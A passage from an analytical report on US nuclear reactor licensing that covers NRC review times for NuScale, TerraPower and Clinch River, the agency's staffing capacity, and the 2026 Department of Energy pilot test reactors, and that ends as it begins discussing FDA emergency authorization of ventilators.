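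According to AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, US nuclear generation more than doubled between the accident and 1990 as plants already under construction opened. The rule changes made those reactors late and expensive, but utilities finished about 50 of them.

### France and South Korea

France built its reactors for a single state-owned utility, in a few standard series. Lovering argues that this is why French costs rose less after the 1986 Chernobyl accident than US costs did after Three Mile Island. French engineers could work out one set of changes and apply it at every plant, whereas US utilities had to adapt each fix to plants that differed from one another.

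French costs still rose with each new series. France also started no new reactors between 1991 and 2007, largely because it already had more nuclear capacity than it needed. Construction therefore stopped even under a friendlier system, which supports the explanation based on demand.

South Korea is the only one of the seven countries where costs appear to have fallen steadily. It first imported nine reactors of three designs, then settled on a standard design of its own under one state-controlled utility. The figures come from that utility, and Koomey and colleagues point out that nobody has audited them independently. Wages were also lower. The Cato Institute article estimates that a reactor in South Korea or China still costs two to three times as much as a coal plant there. If the figures are right, the Korean case shows that costs need not rise sharply under safety regulation, but it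 can't separate the effect of standard designs from those of cheap labour and a patient state owner.

### How long the tightening lasted

Nordhaus, who thinks regulation did great harm, sees two large steps in the tightening of nuclear rules, after the 1971 ruling and after the 1979 accident, rather than the slow, steady accumulation that critics often call a regulatory ratchet. There were also smaller steps. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Timeline of Safety Enhancements to U.S. Nuclear Energy Plants* includes a 1988 rule on surviving a complete loss of AC power, and in 2009 the NRC began requiring new designs to withstand the impact of an airliner. The main period of tightening thus lasted about 17 years, from 1971 to 1988. An industry that doubled every year would have finished most of its growth, or run into some other limit, long before such a period ended.

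The NRC also eased some of its rules. In 1985 it limited its own power to order changes to existing plants. Unless a change was necessary for adequate protection, the agency had to show that the change would make the plant substantially safer and was worth the cost. A court struck the rule down in 1987, and the NRC issued a revised version the next year. In 1989 it also created a combined licence, which lets a utility settle the design and get permission to operate before it starts building. Both reforms directly addressed changes during construction, but by then nearly all the plants affected by such changes had been finished or abandoned. The reforms also left most of the technical requirements in place.

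Congress did not pass the ADVANCE Act until 2024, 45 years after the accident. The act told the NRC to license reactors more efficiently and capped some of its fees, though Pielke notes that applicants must still pay for most of the agency's work. In May 2025 a presidential order gave the agency 18 months to rewrite its rules and set deadlines for its decisions. By then electricity demand was rising again, partly because of data centres, and many environmentalists had come to see nuclear power as a way to limit climate change.

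## NuScale and TerraPower: licensing a new reactor the ordinary way

After nearly a decade without approving a commercial reactor for construction, the NRC issued three construction permits for advanced reactors in 2026, one of which took 14 months. Licensing a new reactor is still slow and expensive, but it didn't clearly delay any of the three best-documented recent projects: NuScale's in Idaho, TerraPower's in Wyoming and the Tennessee Valley Authority's in Tennessee. Licensing could start to delay projects if robots cut construction from years to months, or if dozens of companies applied at once.

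### The routes to a licence

A US developer can still license a reactor under Part 50, the two-step process that most operating reactors went through, according to the NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*. The alternative, Part 52, includes the combined licence and several other approvals.

| Approval | What it covers | What the developer still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permit (Part 50) | The site and a preliminary design | An operating licence |
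| Operating licence (Part 50) | The final design and the plant as built | No further licence |
| Early site permit (Part 52) | The suitability of a site | Permission to build and operate a plant there |
| Design certification (Part 52) | A standard design for use at many sites | A licence for each plant |
| Combined licence (Part 52) | Building and operating a particular plant | Proof that the finished plant matches the licence |

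Design certification is the closest nuclear equivalent of an aircraft's type certificate. The NRC issues it as a federal regulation, so opponents can't normally reopen the certified parts of the design at a hearing about one plant. But the agency must complete a public rulemaking after its engineers finish their review. A simpler option, the standard design approval, records the NRC staff's conclusions but doesn't bind the commissioners.

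### NuScale's certified design and its cancelled plant

NuScale Power, based in Oregon, designed small, factory-built reactor modules that a utility would install up to 12 to a plant. It applied for certification on the last day of 2016. The NRC accepted the application in March 2017 and finished its safety evaluation in August 2020. The rulemaking took another 29 months, and the final rule appeared in January 2023, six years after NuScale applied.

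NuScale said it had spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour on the application. Much of that was engineering any careful company would have done anyway, so the figure overstates the cost of regulation. The effect on the price of electricity depends on how many plants use the design. $500 million comes to about $1,080 per kilowatt of capacity if spread over a single 462-megawatt plant, and about $11 if spread over a hundred.

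By the time the rule came out, NuScale no longer planned to sell that version. The certified module produced 50 megawatts, and the company had raised the output to 77 to make the electricity cheaper. It applied for approval of the larger module three weeks before the NRC published the rule on the smaller one. The second review took 22 months from acceptance, compared with 41 months for the first safety review, so working from an approved design nearly halved the time. (NuScale also had to wait seven months before the NRC accepted the second application.)

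NuScale's first customer, a group of public utilities named Utah Associated Municipal Power Systems, planned to install six of the larger modules on federal land in Idaho. In January 2023 the expected electricity price rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, even after federal subsidies. The estimated cost of the plant had risen from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, which the developers blamed on interest rates and the price of steel and other materials. The utilities had signed up for only about a quarter of the output. They and NuScale cancelled the project that November, two months before they were due to apply for a combined licence.

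So the NRC never had an application for this plant to turn down or delay. A faster design review might have helped by letting the utilities sign contracts before inflation rose sharply in 2021. But $500 million is about 5% of the final estimate, and quicker approval wouldn't have made the plant cheap enough to attract the customers it still needed.

### TerraPower's fuel problem

TerraPower, which Bill Gates co-founded, is building a 345-megawatt reactor called Natrium at Kemmerer, Wyoming. Liquid sodium cools the reactor, and tanks of molten salt store heat so the plant can raise its output to 500 megawatts when demand is high. TerraPower applied for a construction permit on 28 March 2024, and the NRC accepted the application on 21 May.

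The agency first allowed 27 months for the review, which would have ended in August 2026. The Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) reported that the agency moved that date to June 2026 and then brought it forward again. The staff finished their safety evaluation in December 2025. The commissioners held the mandatory hearing in writing and approved the permit on 4 March 2026, 23 months after TerraPower applied.

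Mondaq's *TerraPower Successfully Navigates The NRC Permitting Process* attributes the speed partly to a thorough 14,000-page application and to a layout that separates the reactor from the generating equipment, letting reviewers concentrate on the nuclear part. TerraPower also started early. In a company statement reprinted by Shanahan (2026), in *NRC Approves the Natrium(R) Reactor Construction Permit*, its chief executive says it worked with NRC staff for more than four years. Official review times start only when the agency accepts an application, so they understate how long a new design takes.

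TerraPower had a bigger delay before it applied. Natrium's fuel is uranium enriched to up to 19.75%, compared with about 5% in ordinary reactors, according to New Atlas' *US approves first next-gen nuclear reactor in a decade*. Only Russia sold such fuel commercially. TerraPower gave up on that supply after the invasion of Ukraine, and in December 2022 it postponed the plant's opening from 2028 by at least two years. By mid-2025 the American enrichment company Centrus had made about 900 kilograms, but a reactor of this size needs several tonnes to start. Centrus already had an NRC licence to enrich to this level, so the shortage seems to have been due more to a lack of money and customers than to a lack of permission.

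The permit held up some of the work. TerraPower started on the non-nuclear buildings in 2024 but had to wait for the NRC before it could build the reactor, and said it would begin within weeks of the vote. The NRC finished its technical review nine months early, yet the company is still aiming for 2030, the same target it had when it announced the fuel delay. (Power Magazine's *A Historic First* gives the developer's formal completion date as 28 February 2031.) If the permit had been the main constraint, the opening date should have moved earlier too.

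TerraPower also needs an operating licence. The commissioners stressed that the permit "does not constitute approval of the design", and the company has to submit a final safety analysis of the plant as built. If it waited to apply until the plant was finished, an 18-month review would leave billions of dollars of equipment idle. Applying during construction can avoid most of that delay, but it risks the kind of mid-construction changes that made earlier reactors so expensive.

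### Clinch River's unused permit

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, chose a more conventional design for its Clinch River site. The BWRX-300, made by GE Vernova Hitachi, is a 300-megawatt reactor cooled by ordinary water and similar to larger reactors that TVA already runs. TVA applied in two parts in April and May 2025. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026), the review began in July 2025, the staff finished the safety evaluation in June 2026, and the NRC approved the permit on 29 September after a public hearing in August. The approval came four months ahead of schedule. The NRC had already approved the site in 2019, after a separate review that took three and a half years.

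TVA hasn't said when it will start building at Clinch River, though it already has the construction permit. It expects the plant to enter commercial operation in December 2033, according to BIC Magazine's *NRC approves construction of Tennessee small modular nuclear reactor*, and it will need an operating licence first. A utility in Ontario is already building the same design, which gives TVA a reason to wait and learn from that utility's mistakes.

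| | NuScale, first design | Kemmerer | Clinch River |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval sought | Design certification | Construction permit | Construction permit |
| Application filed | December 2016 | March 2024 | April–May 2025 |
| Review began | March 2017 | May 2024 | July 2025 |
| Safety evaluation | August 2020 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
| Final decision | January 2023 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
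| Review to decision | 5 years 10 months | 21 months | 14 months |
| Expected operation | First plant cancelled | 2030 or 2031 | December 2033 |

A construction permit leaves much of the difficult work to the operating licence, so the table does not prove that the NRC has become five times faster.

Licensing mattered less in these projects than it might have because everything else was slow. At Clinch River, the 14 months of review are about a seventh of the time from the start of the review to the planned opening. If robots could build the plant in a year, an 18-month permit review followed by an 18-month operating-licence review would still take at least three years, and the finished plant would sit unused for the last six months. With a combined licence, 18 months of review and a year of building would take two and a half years. Even that would be too slow for a growth loop that needed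 reactors and doubled every year, unless developers applied well ahead.

### Deadlines and fees

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 gave the NRC new powers to hire people and pay them more. It also set a 25-month limit for combined licences that repeat an already licensed design at or next to an existing nuclear site. Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025, requires the NRC to decide within 18 months on an application to build or operate a new reactor, and within 12 months on an application to keep an existing one running. If the NRC runs late through no fault of the applicant, a cap limits the hourly fees it can collect. Clinch River's permit met the 18-month limit. Kemmerer's would have missed it by about three months, counting from acceptance of the application to the commissioners' vote.

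The ADVANCE Act also cut the hourly fee for advanced-reactor applicants to $148 in 2025, less than half the usual rate. Judging by the NRC's budget, a construction-permit review takes about 16,000 hours, which would cost the applicant around $2.4 million at that rate. This is a tiny fraction of the cost of a reactor, but people who can do the review are scarce.

### How many reviews the NRC could handle

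For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, the NRC requested 161 staff-years for licensing new reactors. It assigned 49 of them to seven construction-permit reviews, or seven each. Another 15 would go to one design certification and 14 to one combined licence. The 16,000-hour estimate assumes that a construction-permit review uses seven staff-years a year for a year and a half, and that each staff-year yields about 1,500 hours of review.

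The same figures give a rough limit on approval capacity. About 38 of the 161 staff-years go to advising companies before they apply and to writing guidance, which leaves 123.

- At seven staff-years each, that is enough for 17 construction-permit reviews at once, or almost 12 decisions a year if each takes 18 months. Every plant also needs an operating licence, and if that takes as much work, the NRC could take about six plants a year through both steps.
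- At 14 staff-years each, it could review almost nine combined licences at once, which also comes to about six plants a year.

This limit is probably too high, since it treats reviewers as interchangeable and leaves nobody for site permits or design certifications. The agency's plans are not far below it. The budget covers nine major reviews this fiscal year, and the accompanying schedule implies about a dozen next year.

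How far six a year would fall short depends on the goal. The Western Journal's *AI's Power Hunger Was Just Given a Nuclear Answer* reports that the Trump administration wants to expand nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. That would take about 11 large reactors of 1,100 megawatts a year, or more than 40 the size of Clinch River's. An industrial explosion would need far more. The US uses about 490 gigawatts of electricity on average, so doubling the supply in a year would take more than 1,600 reactors of 300 megawatts. Even if developers put ten on each site under a single licence, the NRC would have to decide over 160 applications, about 27 times as many as it could handle.

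Moving staff from other work wouldn't close the gap. If all 2,606 people in the proposed budget reviewed combined licences and nobody inspected the existing reactors, the NRC could approve roughly 120 plants a year. That would allow a little over four doublings.

The agency is also losing people. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a net loss of about 500 staff from July 2024 to June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. It also found that the NRC had barely used the ADVANCE Act's hiring and pay powers, apart from $335,000 in bonuses for 18 employees. A tool for identifying the skills the agency lacks has missed several deadlines.

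The proposed budget would cut another 196 posts, or 7%, leaving 2,606. The NRC already had fewer staff than that in June 2026, when its headcount was 2,477, according to the GAO report cited in Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026). Hiring therefore seems to be a tighter constraint than the cut.

Freedom Bunker, which strongly supports the reforms, argues that the staff losses did little harm because reviews got faster anyway. It notes that the NRC had about 4,000 employees in 2010 and still took nearly four years to license two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. That is a fair argument against simply hiring more people, but the faster reviews came at a time when there were few applications. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the agency could meet its targets because it was "pretty much in a one-at-a-time framework", and that reviewing several different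 technologies at once would be harder (EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*). He also worries about skills, because many of those who left were senior specialists.

AI might increase the NRC's review capacity faster than hiring could, but the agency's ambitions are modest so far. Its chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, wants reviewers to find information sooner and inspectors to spend less time on administration, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. If AI made every reviewer ten times as productive, the rough limit would rise from six plants a year to 60. Applicants would have the same tools, though. The prospect of work like NuScale's two million hours of labour deters companies from filing, so the NRC should expect many more applications once software can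 do most of that work.

### Building the same reactor again

The estimate of six plants a year assumes that every application is for a new design. An industry building thousands of reactors would copy a few designs, so reviewers shouldn't have to study the same components again for each plant.

In the last wave of applications, the NRC reviewed the Vogtle reactors, which use Westinghouse's AP1000 design, as a reference plant so that later applicants could adopt its conclusions. Vogtle got its licences in 2012. Licences for the same design at Levy County and Turkey Point, both in Florida, took more than eight years each. A court ruling on nuclear waste held up all licensing for two of those years, and neither utility was in much of a hurry, since neither ended up building. The delays therefore don't prove that copies are hard to approve, but certifying the design clearly left questions about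 each site to resolve.

Some more recent evidence is encouraging. NuScale's second review took about half as long as its first. Senator Shelley Moore Capito said the NRC has also nearly halved the time and cost of renewing an old reactor's licence (EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Opening Statement at Hearing to Examine Proposed NRC FY2027 Budget*). TVA says Clinch River's permit establishes a path for future BWRX-300 applicants (T&D World's *TVA Receives Construction Permit for Clinch River BWRX-300 Advanced Nuclear Reactor*). Reviewers will surely reuse their work, but a construction permit legally settles much less than a design certification, so the second BWRX-300 won't have the protection of a certified design.

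If a repeat application took a quarter of the work of a new one, the NRC could approve about 24 plants a year. With ten reactors at each site, that would add 72 gigawatts a year. If construction kept pace, this would meet the administration's 2050 target in just over four years, but each year's additions would equal only about 15% of current US electricity use.

To speed up licensing much further, the NRC would have to stop deciding on each plant individually. Executive Order 14300 directs it to consider general licences for small reactors, which would let anyone who met published conditions go ahead without a separate decision. That would be a step towards self-certification, and it would do more for growth than any plausible increase in NRC staff.

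### Critics of the faster reviews

Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, called the shortened review of Kemmerer reckless. He objected that sodium can catch fire and that the plant would lack a conventional containment building. Others worry about the agency itself. Trump fired one of its commissioners in June 2025, and another resigned soon after. In *Trump has undermined the agency*, Nilsen (2026) reports that Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, said political influence over a nuclear regulator puts the whole country at risk and gave the Fukushima accident as an example. Nilsen also saw an internal proposal to cut annual inspection hours at existing plants by 40%.

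A rule that the NRC finalised in October 2026 raised similar fears. It lets applicants reuse test data from reactors that the Energy and Defense Departments have authorised. Opponents said this could bypass independent civilian oversight, especially where the data are classified (FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*). The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently and that no safety requirement had changed. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, had promised senators "no rubber-stamping" in May, but he didn't directly answer their questions about how the agency would check the other departments' data, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*.

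Neither side has much evidence yet. The NRC can cite completed safety evaluations, but no reactor approved on the new schedules has operated. A missed fault might not appear for years, as with the 737 MAX. The proposed cut in inspections is easier to criticise, because it would affect plants already running without making new designs safer.

Some supporters of nuclear power have different worries. In *Resignation of a top US nuclear regulator seen as an attack* (Kaufman, 2025), Emmet Penney of the Foundation for American Innovation says a "regulatory whipsaw" could strangle the industry's revival, and Mark Nelson, a nuclear consultant, says a respected NRC protects projects from endless lawsuits. TerraPower is exposed to both problems. It got its construction permit from one set of commissioners in 2026 but may need its operating licence from another around 2030, after the reactor has been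 built.

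## The 2026 test reactors that did not need an NRC licence

Five new reactors started up in the United States between June and August 2026 without a licence from the NRC. The Department of Energy approved them instead, under an executive order President Trump signed in May 2025. The first reactor sustained a chain reaction less than ten months after the department selected it. This is good evidence that a determined government can get prototypes past a slow regulator, but weaker evidence about commercial power, because at least three of the five ran at under 100 watts and a company that wants to sell electricity still needs an NRC licence.

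### An exception in the Atomic Energy Act

Until the mid-1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress then gave regulation to the NRC. The research side eventually became part of the Department of Energy, which kept the right to approve its own reactors. Under the Atomic Energy Act, nobody needs an NRC licence to build or run a reactor "under contract with and for the account of" the department. A 1974 law limits this exception by requiring an NRC licence for a new demonstration reactor if it supplies a utility's grid, or if its purpose is to show that the design is suitable for commercial use.

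Executive Order 14301, published in the Federal Register as *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025), gets around that limit by classifying the new reactors as research. It states that test reactors that produce no commercial electricity serve to establish "fundamental technological viability", and so fall under the department's jurisdiction as long as it has "sufficient control" over them. The order created a pilot programme for reactors outside the national laboratories and told the department to approve at least three, which were supposed to reach criticality by 4 July 2026, the 250th anniversary of US independence. Each successful applicant would get help from a team of officials who reported directly to the energy secretary.

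On 12 August 2025 the Department of Energy selected 11 projects from ten companies. The companies had to supply their own money and sites, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE fast tracks test reactor projects* (2025), but they didn't need an NRC licence.

The claim that these reactors are for research looks strained. The U.S. Department of Energy describes the Reactor Pilot Program as a way to "fast-track commercial licensing", and one participant, Last Energy, plans to test the full-size core of the reactor it wants to sell. The companies also pay all the costs, although the exception is for reactors built for the department's account. An opponent could use these facts in court. Even if judges accepted the research label, it wouldn't cover a plant that sold power to the public, so the department can't use this order to license ordinary power stations.

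### From agreement to readiness review

A private developer goes through five stages, which Freedom Bunker (2026) lists:

1. The developer signs a partnership agreement with the department.
2. A nuclear safety design agreement settles the approach to safety that the design has to follow.
3. The developer submits a preliminary safety analysis of the reactor, its building and its planned operations.
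4. The final safety analysis sets out in detail how the developer will run the reactor safely.
5. In a readiness review, the department checks that the staff, equipment and procedures are ready. It can then authorize start-up.

Deployable Energy completed the last two of these stages in 39 days. It got its preliminary analysis approved on 22 May 2026 and its final one on 11 June, and its reactor went critical on 30 June, according to slides by the department's assistant secretary for nuclear energy (Garrish (2026), *Reactor Pilot Program Update*). Aalo Atomics took four months to complete the same two stages.

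Much of the time saved came from building before the safety work was finished. Aalo broke ground at least four months before the department approved its preliminary analysis, whereas TerraPower had to wait for its NRC permit before starting on the reactor itself. Aalo took eight months from groundbreaking to criticality by its president's count, or about ten according to Freedom Bunker. Building early risks having to tear out work if reviewers object, but that costs far less on a small test reactor than on a billion-dollar power station.

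The department also put a lot of people on these projects. Forty reviewers from the department and the NRC attended Aalo's final design review, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Aalo and Antares progress on Reactor Pilot Program* (2026). No agency could give hundreds of projects that much attention without hiring many more engineers.

The department also shortened its safety rules. NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) compared the new internal orders with the old ones and found that officials had cut 750 pages, or about two-thirds. The cuts included hundreds of pages on training guards and securing nuclear material, and the new orders weakened protections for groundwater. The department gave the orders to the companies before the public knew they existed. It called this part of an "iterative effort", but the copies NPR saw in January 2026 had "Approved"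 on their covers. In February the department also created an exclusion that lets advanced reactors avoid a full environmental review.

### Five reactors in nine weeks

| Developer | Site | Selected | Critical | Highest power reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antares Nuclear | Idaho National Laboratory | 12 August 2025 | 4 June 2026 | Under 100 watts |
| Valar Atomics | Emery County, Utah | 12 August 2025 | 18 June 2026 | 100 kilowatts of heat |
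| Deployable Energy | Idaho National Laboratory | April 2026 | 30 June 2026 | Under 1 watt |
| Aalo Atomics | Idaho National Laboratory | 12 August 2025 | 4 July 2026 | Under 10 watts |
| Oklo | Near Lockhart, Texas | 12 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | "Low power", with no figure |

Department of Energy announcements confirm the first four criticality dates. Oklo's date comes from Freedom Bunker, and World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026) reported the event the next day.

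When Deployable's reactor started, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) declared that it had fulfilled the president's order. That claim is generous, because the order's target was for a programme outside the national laboratories, and by the 4 July deadline only Valar had started a reactor outside one. Deployable wasn't in the pilot, since the department had picked it for a successor programme, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad. Oklo's reactor started a month after the deadline and was the second outside a laboratory and the first on private land.

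The location matters because the department had approved reactors at its Idaho laboratory for decades. Antares' Mark-0 was the 53rd built there since 1951, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Celebrates First Advanced Reactor Criticality* (2026). A company could also run a physics test without the pilot. Los Alamos National Laboratory started a small experimental reactor at a government facility in Nevada before Antares started its reactor, and Westinghouse tested a one-fifth-scale reactor at the Nevada facility in August. The deadline and the dedicated teams probably made the Idaho projects much faster, but the order's legal innovation mattered most for Valar and Oklo.

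Seven of the 11 projects chosen in August 2025 had still not reached criticality by late November 2026, though two were close. Last Energy, which is building at a Texas A&M campus, announced on 7 October that the department had approved its final safety analysis, according to The Vanguard USA's *Last Energy’s Texas pilot reactor clears DOE safety analysis* (2026). Radiant got the same approval later that month for its one-megawatt Kaleidos reactor at the Idaho laboratory. Both then moved to readiness reviews. Deep Fission, which wants to run reactors underground, was at an earlier stage, having received its safety design approval by August. The Idaho laboratory also expected to start MARVEL, its own small reactor outside the pilot, in December.

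### What a test at ten watts can show

Criticality means that each fission triggers, on average, exactly one more. A reactor can be critical at almost any power, so developers usually start near zero. The test shows whether the core's behaviour matches the computer models and whether the operators can start the reaction, hold it steady and stop it. It also shows that the company can obtain fuel, assemble a core and get through a government review, which many reactor start-ups had never done.

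A near-zero-power test can't show whether the cooling works, because there is hardly any heat to remove. Antares and Aalo ran their reactors without coolant. Patel (2026) notes in *Aalo Atomics’ Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* that Aalo used a separate "Critical Test Reactor". The full-power test that Aalo plans for 2027 would produce 30 megawatts of heat, at least three million times as much as the near-zero-power test.

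The hardest safety problems also appear at higher power. When a reactor shuts down after running for months, the radioactive products that have built up in its fuel initially give off roughly 6% of its full heat. For a 30-megawatt reactor that is nearly 2 megawatts, which the operators can't switch off. The core at Three Mile Island melted because this kind of heat was not removed. The department's statement that the Antares test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely" therefore goes far beyond what a dry test at under 100 watts could establish. Such a test also could not show how the materials age, how often the plant breaks down or what its electricity would cost.

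Valar went furthest. Its reactor produced 100 kilowatts of heat on 2 July, some of which became electricity for an Nvidia Spark, a desktop computer for AI work. Garrish's slides describe that output as full power, but another slide in the set lists the design's rating as about 250 kilowatts.

Radiant's test should provide much better evidence than any of these. Its safety analysis is the first in the programme to cover full-power operation, and the company plans to run Kaleidos for the equivalent of 60 days at full power. Oklo (2026) announced in November that the department had cleared its reactor for unrestricted operation. The company will mainly use it for training, equipment tests and research on medical isotopes.

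### The case for lighter rules, and the objections

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Celebrates Fourth Criticality Ahead of July 4th Goal* (2026) presents the programme as proof that regulatory reform can speed up innovation. Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* makes a more careful case, accepting that these are not commercial reactors and that 4 July was chosen partly for publicity. It mainly argues that the US nuclear industry had stopped building prototypes. When a company's first working reactor is also its first commercial plant, every mistake turns up when it is most expensive to fix, as happened at Vogtle.

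The article measures progress on NASA's nine-point technology readiness scale. It says the programme moves designs from level 3, where researchers have shown that an idea works in principle, to level 5 or 6, where they test hardware in realistic conditions. That rating seems too high for the tests at a few watts, since realistic conditions for a power reactor include heat and coolant. It would be fair for a reactor that had completed a run like Radiant's.

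Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists argues instead that the designs needed stricter safety and environmental reviews before anyone built them, because they had existed mostly on paper. In Common Dreams' *'Making America Unsafe Again'*, he warns that any reactor can have a severe accident, "no matter how small, no matter how safe it looks on paper". The department replied that exempted reactors would still face some environmental review.

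Lyman's objection is much stronger for Aalo's 30-megawatt test and Radiant's two months at full power than for a reactor running at ten watts, which builds up so little radioactive material that even a bad accident would probably harm only people nearby. A sensible system would tighten its requirements as power rises. The number of deleted pages doesn't show whether the new orders do that, because the old ones may have been quite repetitive. But the department had promised the president a result by a particular date, so it was badly placed to judge its own reviews, and by keeping the new orders private it prevented outsiders from checking them while their findings could still have made a difference.

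### Reusing the results at the NRC

A company would gain little from a test reactor's data if the NRC made it prove everything again. Executive Order 14300, signed on the same day as the pilot's order, required the NRC to create a faster route for designs that the Energy or Defense Department had already tested. The NRC proposed its rule on reusing test data in April 2026 and finalised it on 22 October. Applicants can use it from 25 November.

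ExecutiveGov explains that an applicant who reuses data must still identify every difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. For example, a company that had tested a dry core at ten watts would have to explain how that evidence applies to a hot core filled with sodium. The NRC may then look less closely at whatever the other department has already examined.

Voluntary guidance that took effect on 23 November explains how to prepare such an application. The draft advised developers to plan for the NRC from the start and write their Energy Department documents with a later licence in mind, according to the National Law Review's *The NRC Seeks Public Comment by May 18 on Interim Guidance* (2026). A company that followed this advice could avoid doing much of its safety analysis twice, though it would still have to file a complete application.

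According to FedScoop, the NRC's review remains legally independent because nothing in the rule hands its decisions to another department. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service and other anti-nuclear groups had complained that the proposal would change the safety standard (NIRS, 2026). In response to such comments, the NRC added a subsection clarifying that the standards stay the same.

In practice the review may become less independent. Before the rule, a weak Energy Department review endangered mainly the people near a test site. If NRC staff now look less closely at what the department has approved, a flaw it missed could carry over into a commercial design and every copy of it. The NRC is also reducing other checks. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that in November the NRC narrowed the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts.

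Some critics no longer trust the NRC's own reviews. The agency approved construction of four gas-cooled reactors beside a chemical plant in Texas. In *Approval of Construction of Four Containment-Free Reactors is Another Clear Sign*, Lyman (2026) called the approval a failure "of the highest order" and linked its speed to the administration's orders. He objected partly because the design lacks a conventional containment building. Engineers disagree about whether such reactors need one, so the approval doesn't by itself prove that reviewers cut corners.

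### How many years the programme saved

Abilene Christian University in Texas waited about two years, from 2022 to 2024, for NRC permission to build a one-megawatt test reactor designed with Natura Resources, which later joined the pilot. The university would also have needed an operating licence. The four pilot projects that reached criticality took 10 to 12 months from selection to start-up, including most of the construction. Their reactors were mostly simpler than Natura's, so the comparison overstates the time saved, but the pilot probably still saved each company at least a year on its prototype, and perhaps two or three.

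The saving for commercial power is much less certain. The NRC aims to review a first-of-a-kind reactor in 18 months, and test data might shorten that. If a company that would otherwise have gone straight to the NRC spends a year on a prototype, and the data cut its review from 18 months to 12, it ends up six months behind. It saves time only if the prototype reveals a mistake that would have delayed the commercial plant by more than six months, or if it can test and apply at the same time. A company that would have built a prototype anyway keeps the whole saving. The NRC's rule took effect only in late November, so nobody has yet gone from a pilot reactor to a commercial licence.

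The companies' schedules are ambitious. Antares has dismantled Mark-0 to make room for Mark-1, which it wants to run at full electrical power for six months in 2027. It promises power for the military in 2028. Aalo plans its first commercial plant for 2028 and more than a gigawatt of capacity by the end of 2030. Fuel could delay these companies as much as approval could. Deployable abandoned an earlier design because its more highly enriched fuel was too expensive and scarce, according to POWER Magazine's *Deployable Energy’s Unity Nuclear Reactor Achieves Criticality at INL* (2026).

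Building prototypes faster may matter more for long-run growth than for the first commercial plant, because reactor designers often need operating data from one generation to improve the next. If approval takes a few months, a company could test a new generation every year, as Antares plans to do. The NRC's review would then delay each commercial version without slowing the rate of improvement.

### How far the government went around approval

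The pilot supports the reply that governments under pressure will find a way round their regulators. The first reactor started just over a year after Trump signed the order, and Congress didn't have to pass a new law. The administration wanted nuclear power partly for data centres, so similar pressure would probably exist during an industrial explosion. But developers still needed approval. The government moved the decision to a department that wanted the reactors built, gave it a deadline and let it rewrite the rules.

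The executive order did not exempt commercial power reactors from NRC licensing, probably because the law gives commercial licensing to the NRC and an executive order can't change that. Caution is an unlikely explanation, since the same administration dismissed an NRC commissioner and imposed deadlines on the agency.

A government can avoid NRC licensing for more than prototypes if it uses the power itself. The Defense Department may regulate its own non-commercial reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposed rule for licensing reactors authorized by DOE, DOD* (2026). In August 2026 the Army awarded up to $2.2 billion to five companies to build and operate small reactors on its bases. The same approach might work for government-owned laboratories or data centres, but privately owned factories would need a different arrangement.

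Mass production would be harder to carry out without NRC approval. Doubling US electricity supply with one-megawatt reactors like Radiant's would take about 490,000 of them, far too many to license one at a time. The NRC has proposed separate rules for such small reactors, with permits in 6 to 12 months, but Radiant already needs the agency's permission for its factory. Radiant has applied for a licence to receive nuclear fuel in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and prepare it for its reactors. The NRC accepted the application for review in May 2026 but had not granted the licence by late November. Radiant would need a further licence to load the fuel into finished reactors there.

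## Pandemic ventilators and commercial spacecraft: two legal ways around approval

In April 2020 the FDA authorized a NASA-designed ventilator nine days after it passed a critical test at a New York medical school. This was an emergency authorization, which is temporary and depends on a declared threat to health or security. Commercial spacecraft have a statutory exemption, which lets US companies carry paying passengers into space in vehicles that no authority has certified as safe for those passengers. Congress created the exemption in 2004 to help a young industry develop and has extended it several times. The spacecraft law would be a much more useful model for a government that wanted to waive approvals for the sake of growth.

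### The legal test for an emergency authorization

The FDA puts ventilators in its middle risk class. A maker normally gets one cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker's answers, and clearance usually takes several months. The maker must also register its factory and run a quality system that meets FDA rules.

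Section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act offers a faster route in three steps:

1. An official determines that there is an emergency or a threat of one. The text in U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* (2021) allows four grounds: a risk of domestic attack with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent; a risk of such an attack, or another imminent threat to life, facing US forces; a public health emergency that affects national security or Americans abroad and involves such an agent or a disease it may cause; or a "material threat" identified under a separate biodefence law.
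2. The health secretary declares that the circumstances justify emergency use of a type of product.
3. The FDA decides whether a particular product passes the legal test.

To pass, the product must address a serious or life-threatening disease, and it must be reasonable to believe that it may be effective. Its known and potential benefits must outweigh its known and potential risks, and there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) explains that "may be effective" requires less evidence than normal approval. An approved alternative counts as unavailable if there isn't enough of it. Ventilators met the condition on alternatives because hospitals had good approved machines but expected to run out of them.

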